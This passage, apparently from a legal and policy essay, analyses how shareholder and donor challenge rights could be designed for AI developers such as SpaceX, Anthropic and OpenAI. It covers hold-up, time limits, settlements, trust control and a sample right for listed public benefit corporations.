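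At the offer price, 0.5% of SpaceX was worth almost $9 billion. The cost of a trial doesn't rise in proportion to a company's value, so a percentage threshold that works at a $1 billion company excludes nearly every shareholder at a $1 trillion one. Delaware's $2 million alternative for listed PBCs solves that problem. But a $2 million holder bears almost none of the cost of delay, so some other rule has to prevent hold-up.

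A minimum holding period blocks challenges from people who buy shares the week before a financing in order to threaten it, without burdening long-term holders. But at a newly listed company, it also protects insiders just when outsiders are reading the first public documents. With a one-year period, nobody who bought Anthropic's shares in the November 2026 listing could challenge anything until November 2027.

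Rivals gain from the delay itself, so they demand more to settle. Excluding them would end those demands, but it would also remove the challengers best able to pay for a long case. Musk's case against OpenAI took 21 months to reach a verdict, and jurors saw Greg Brockman's journal because Musk could afford the discovery. A less drastic rule would let rivals sue but require them to declare their interest and restrict technical records to their outside lawyers.

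Companies can also rule out some challenges by contract before any dispute arises. In a covenant not to sue, investors promise not to bring certain claims. Weiss mentions these covenants as a way for startups to protect directors who put safety ahead of profit, but they could also protect directors who ignored safety.

### What triggers the right

If outside parties can challenge any decision, they can choose the one that is most expensive to delay. A narrower right would apply only when insiders' interests are likely to differ from the company's, as with a contract between a developer and its founder's other business. California's right to 21 days' notice from OpenAI is similarly limited to a few listed changes. Narrowing the right reduces hold-up without weakening the claims it still covers. But insiders can avoid a narrow right. They could, for example, split a $300 million contract into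 several that are each too small to trigger it.

Another way to narrow a right is to require more detail at the start of a case. Lowndes' *What SpaceX's Record IPO Means for Shareholder Disputes* explains that SpaceX's bylaws apply the strict standards of federal securities law to cases in state court and arbitration, so investors must state specific facts in their first filing. The law firm calls this novel and untested. The rule would stop suits based on suspicion alone, including those where the company's documents would have confirmed the suspicion.

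Texas's 2025 law both allowed stricter pleading rules and narrowed inspection rights, according to Truth on the Market's *SpaceX and the New Geography of Corporate Governance* (2026). Either change might be reasonable alone, but together they mean a shareholder needs more facts to sue and has fewer ways to get them. As a result, insiders who hide a breach well are safer than careless ones.

### Whether a challenge halts the decision

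How much a challenger can extract by threatening delay depends mostly on whether the challenge halts the decision. Merger suits settled cheaply because judges rarely halted the deals. But nervous lenders can stall a Californian housing project without a court order, so a rule against automatic halts won't remove the whole cost of delay. The AI developer also needs an early ruling to reassure investors.

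Suppose a case takes 18 months and the delay costs the company $200 million, or about $11 million a month. A judge reviews every claim after two months, dismissing 80% of the weak claims and, by mistake, 20% of the strong ones. Suppose also that dismissal would end the delay, and that the parties settle before she rules. A weak claim against a compliant company then settles for about $30 million, and a strong claim against a company in breach settles for about $130 million. Breaching therefore costs a company about $100 million more than complying, up from $55 million without the hearing, and compliant companies pay less than a third of what they would pay without it.

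An early hearing favours insiders who hide things, because the judge considers the claim before the shareholder has seen any emails. It works best if the shareholder can read the most important records first.

Judges can also make challengers cover a developer's losses when an order halting its work turns out to be wrong. In federal court, a plaintiff who wins a preliminary injunction normally has to post a bond for this purpose. A $200 million bond would deter someone who was bluffing, but it would also deter a pension fund with a good claim, and it might not deter a wealthy rival.

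Developers influence how much a delay would cost them. Mowshowitz calculates from Anthropic's registration statement that the company had $131 billion on hand before its listing, against computing commitments of roughly $800 billion. With that much cash, it could probably postpone a share sale for several months. OpenAI put itself in a weaker position in 2025 by accepting SoftBank's deadline.

### How long challengers have

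A short time limit reduces hold-up because a challenger can't save a claim for the week of a financing or wait until the company is worth more. But it also rewards concealment, since under a flat one-year limit, an executive who hid an overpriced contract for 13 months could no longer be sued over it. Courts often start the period when the challenger should have known about the breach, but in Musk's case it took a trial to settle what he knew.

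A company could instead trigger a short deadline for challenges by publishing a fair account of its decision, with a much longer deadline for anything it doesn't publish. A developer that wanted certainty before a share sale could disclose a founder's contract a year ahead. Insiders who hid something would still face the longer deadline. People would still argue about whether an account was fair, but the evidence would be a public document instead of a plaintiff's memory.

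### Who gets the money and who pays the lawyers

If damages go to the challenger, a large enough claim gives him bargaining power even if he will probably lose, as Musk's $134 billion claim did. If damages go to the company, he has less to gain from exaggerating them, but directors who broke their duty still have to pay.

It's harder to say who should receive damages when directors have neglected a public purpose. Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a "public benefit" fund, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, and a similar fund could also receive damages. But if insiders decided how to spend the fund, they would keep control of the money they had paid, so a judge should choose the recipient.

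Lawyers' fees largely determine which derivative suits small shareholders bring, so Texas's ban on fees for winning only extra disclosure is one of its better rules. Law360's *Del. Justices Nix $16M Fee Award In SpaceX Investment Fight* reports that Delaware's Supreme Court also limited fees, cancelling an award against a fund manager over a failed $50 million investment in SpaceX. The court found that his limited breach of the duty of candour didn't justify making him pay all the expenses. The case wasn't about how SpaceX is run, but a similar approach would limit what challengers could collect for exposing a minor fault.

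Fees based on a percentage of the money recovered don't work for safety cases. A suit that makes a developer finish its tests before a release recovers no money from which the lawyers can take 20%. Paying lawyers for reasonable hours would make these cases possible, though they might then work more hours than necessary.

### Secret settlements

Outsiders don't know whether Apple changed how it treats chatbots or just paid Musk's companies to end their suit. If a judge had to approve and publish every settlement, a challenger with a weak claim would find it harder to get paid to drop it. A challenger with a strong claim would lose less, because she could still win changes that benefit everyone.

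Court approval of a settlement works poorly when nobody opposes it, as with disclosure-only merger settlements. Allowing other shareholders or an attorney general to object would help. Publishing settlements lets other people see how much a company will pay, which could attract more weak claims.

### Who can overrule the challenger

A challenger that nobody can overrule can hold out for as long as it likes, but it is hardly a check on insiders if they can overrule it. Anthropic's structure raises the problem of insider control. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) says that the Long-Term Benefit Trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove the directors who make up a majority of the board. But HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust elects only three directors by itself. According to the article, the trust also nominates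 a seventh director, who could break ties, but can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control.

HeadTopics appears to be rewriting another outlet's story, so its account may not be exactly right. If it is, the founders can keep out a director they distrust and protect one they like, and the trust's majority depends partly on their agreement. They can keep using this power because their special share has no expiry date, according to Legal 500. If the founders can't agree on a vote, its votes are cast in the same proportions as everyone else's, which gives other shareholders more influence.

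Investors with the power to override a guardian would probably use it well if the guardian blocked a sale to get a favour, because the blocked sale would lose them money. They would use it badly if the guardian blocked a profitable but dangerous release. Fried and Reiter, in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, nevertheless expect companies that install guardians in future to copy Anthropic's kill switch.

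The Standard describes another safeguard at Anthropic. If someone who isn't bound by the company's mission acquires the trust's special stock, the directors must still follow the charter's public benefit provisions. Shareholders would then be the main people who could enforce those provisions.

### How the three developers compare

| Design choice | SpaceX | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
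| Who may challenge | Holders of 3%, for derivative suits | Any holder, for most derivative suits; holders of $2 million of stock, for suits over the balancing duty | Holders of 2%, for suits over the balancing duty; two attorneys general, for charity law |
| What triggers the right | An alleged breach, described in detail | An alleged breach; the trust can change its directors without one | An alleged breach; any safety decision, for the Foundation's committee |
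| Does a challenge halt the decision? | Only if a judge orders it | Only if a judge orders it | The committee can halt a release; a suit needs a judge's order |
| When a judge tests the merits | No fixed date, and after a wait of about three months for the board's answer | No fixed date | No fixed date |
| Time limit | Usually four years for breach of duty | Usually three years for breach of duty | Usually three years for shareholders; ten for California's attorney general over charitable assets |
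| Who receives the money | The company, in derivative suits | The company, in derivative suits | The company, in derivative suits; the charity, when a state recovers its assets |
| Who pays the lawyers | No fees for derivative suits that win only disclosure | The judge may award fees if the suit helped the company | The same as Anthropic; the Foundation also pays for some of California's experts |
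| Are settlements public? | A judge approves derivative settlements; individual ones can be private | The same | The same; the states published their conditions |
| Who can overrule the challenger | Independent directors can end a derivative suit | Founders and employees together can overrule the trust | Nobody outside the Foundation can overrule its committee |

SpaceX's rules reduce hold-up mostly by reducing every kind of challenge, including small direct claims that only a class could afford to bring. Professor Lipton, quoted in The D&O Diary, says the provisions together may dramatically reduce shareholders' practical ability to bring collective claims.

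A suit over SpaceX's prospectus could soon test the waivers. National Law Review reports that SpaceX's share price has fallen from its early high, which gives some buyers a loss to sue over. They wouldn't have to prove SpaceX meant to mislead them. If they brought a class suit, the Texas court would have to decide whether the waiver is valid. The buyers probably can't escape the bylaws by saying they never agreed to them, since the law generally treats buying shares as consent.

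Few companies have copied SpaceX so far. Mohsen Manesh, a law professor at the University of Oregon, could name only one other, Zion Oil & Gas, that had adopted an arbitration bylaw since the SEC changed its policy. Large investors such as the California pension fund CalPERS oppose SpaceX's system. Anthropic's shareholders are safer because Delaware law stands in the way of mandatory arbitration, but nobody knows whether the Federal Arbitration Act overrides that law. Manesh argues that it doesn't, because the state is a party to a company's charter and has not agreed to arbitrate. No court has ruled on his theory.

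### A sample right for a listed PBC

The following draft is the author's illustration and doesn't reproduce any statute or charter.

1. Shareholders who together have held $2 million of the company's stock for six months may challenge a decision. The holding period doesn't apply during the company's first six months on the exchange.
2. Challengers who compete with the company, or who take money from a competitor, must say so when they file.
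3. Challengers may read what the board and its safety committee saw before the decision, along with test results and written warnings from the safety staff. Only their outside lawyers and experts may read trade secrets.
4. They may claim that directors had a personal interest in the decision, ignored a serious risk they knew about, or broke a safety commitment that the company had published.
5. Within 60 days of filing, a judge decides whether the claim has a reasonable chance of success, and dismisses it if it doesn't.
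6. The decision goes ahead in the meantime. A judge may halt it only if the challengers show that a breach is likely and that money couldn't repair the harm.
7. Nobody may take money or a favour for dropping a challenge. A settlement must benefit the company or its public purpose, and a judge must approve and publish it. If the case led to an important change, the company pays the challengers' lawyers for reasonable hours.
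8. Challengers have one year from the day the company publishes a fair account of the decision. If it never does, they have ten years from the decision itself.

The rules on halts and payments are meant to prevent hold-up, since the low threshold does not. The right to records will also be more useful to challengers if the company has a safety committee that keeps good records. Fan and Nguyen propose a law requiring AI startups to have a board safety committee.

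The early hearing would slightly weaken deterrence if judges never halted anything. If it ended 80% of weak claims and 20% of strong ones, a weak claim would cost the company an average of $1 million and a strong one $48 million. The gap would be $47 million, compared with $55 million without the hearing. The possibility of a halt more than makes up for this. If judges halted the decision in half of the strong cases and 2% of the weak ones, and the company ended each halt by agreeing to new terms that cost it half as much as the delay would, a strong claim would cost it an average of $98 million and a weak one $3 million, a gap of $95 million.

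### Musk's suit under the sample right

The sample right wouldn't have covered Musk's suit, because he sued as a donor and OpenAI had no listed shares. If a similar right had existed for donors, several of its rules would have made little difference, because his ownership of xAI was already public knowledge and the judge refused to halt the restructuring under ordinary law. She would have refused under the sample right too.

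The 60-day hearing would have fallen in early October 2024, about five months before the judge's first opinion on the merits. But she called the existence of a charitable trust a toss-up, and a claim with an even chance should pass the hearing, so OpenAI would still have faced a long case.

The time limit would have changed more. OpenAI announced its capped-profit arm in 2019, so the deadline for challenging it would probably have passed in 2020. Donors would have had until October 2026 to challenge the restructuring that OpenAI completed in October 2025. A trial might have decided whether that restructuring was lawful, rather than what Musk knew in 2021. But Musk would have had to challenge it, and OpenAI says he didn't amend his complaint after the final plan appeared.

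Under the sample right, Musk couldn't have asked for more than $100 billion for himself or traded his remaining claims for a private favour in mediation. He might have sued anyway, since a rival can profit from a developer's troubles without any payment. The sample right wouldn't have stopped OpenAI from sending subpoenas to Encode and The Midas Project, so it would need another rule to protect groups that support a challenge without joining it.

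### Microsoft's consent under the sample right

Microsoft didn't need to sue or accuse anyone of a breach, so a hearing on the merits would have been irrelevant to its talks with OpenAI. The ban on private payments wouldn't have applied either, and it shouldn't apply. Microsoft had paid for its profit claim and its licence, and a rule that made it give them up for nothing would discourage future investors.

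After a listing, shareholders could at least have read the board's papers on the $250 billion Azure contract. If the directors had never compared Microsoft's prices with a competitor's, the papers would have shown that. A claim would still have been difficult, because OpenAI's directors did not obviously gain from paying Microsoft too much.

Parties can limit hold-up over a consent right more effectively when they write the contract. They could agree that if they can't settle on a price for consent, an independent expert will set it at the amount the holder would lose. In the earlier merger example, the investor would have received $60 million instead of $280 million. OpenAI and Microsoft have already agreed to use an expert panel to check whether OpenAI has reached AGI. The drawback of limiting the price of consent is that investors would pay less for shares with a weaker veto, so founders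 would raise less money at the start.

### Are courts too slow for AI?

A developer can release a model and train its successor before a judge decides whether the release was proper. Musk waited seven months for a first opinion on the merits and 21 months for a verdict. Fraud claims at SpaceX could take longer, since they must go through the Texas court before arbitration.

Judges can work faster when the parties need an answer. When Twitter sued Musk in Delaware in July 2022 to make him complete his purchase of the company, the judge scheduled a trial for October, and Musk completed the purchase before the trial. Safety disputes may need more expert evidence than merger disputes do, but the 60-day hearing would address a limited question. If the safety staff warned the directors, the judge would mainly need to know what the staff told them and what the directors did about it.

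A slow court benefits insiders if the decision can go ahead while the case is pending, and the challenger if it can't. The sample right gives insiders some of this advantage to avoid giving it to the challenger.

A lawsuit will rarely stop a release that outsiders first hear about on launch day. Someone with access to the tests must be able to stop it, as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can. The prospect of a suit can still influence the decision, because directors who expect outsiders to read the test results within a few months have a reason to read them first. It gives much less protection against a harm too large for any later judgment to repair.

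### Do shareholders' rights serve only profit?

Most shareholders want their share price to rise, and an unsafe release may raise it. The Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis told Boston 25 News that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing Musk's very high offer on the grounds that they didn't trust him to run the site. Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) can take such concerns into account. If shareholders sue to make them put profit first, the suit may undo the protection that the PBC form was meant to provide.

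The sample right is meant to prevent hold-up by limiting the grounds for a challenge. A shareholder couldn't challenge the board for delaying a model too long out of caution, but she could challenge a contract that enriched a director, even if the company described it as safety spending. Without that exception, a founder could sell the company overpriced testing services from his own business and call any objection an attack on the mission.

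Limiting the grounds for suing doesn't give profit-seeking investors a reason to sue over an unsafe release that raised the share price. Such suits would depend on shareholders who care about the company's purpose, such as a nonprofit that buys $2 million of stock. There would probably be few of them, and some might want things the public doesn't. People who own no shares would still have to rely on an attorney general or on other laws.

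Public benefit is also hard to measure. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Boston 25 News that the real test will come when it becomes costly. A suit over a broken safety commitment avoids the measurement problem because a judge only has to compare what the company promised with what it did. But companies might respond by promising less. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's registration statement to mean that the company won't slow development unilaterally, so a shareholder who wanted it to do so could not accuse it of breaking a promise. California's SB 53 limits this retreat by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework, whether or not their shareholders could sue over it.
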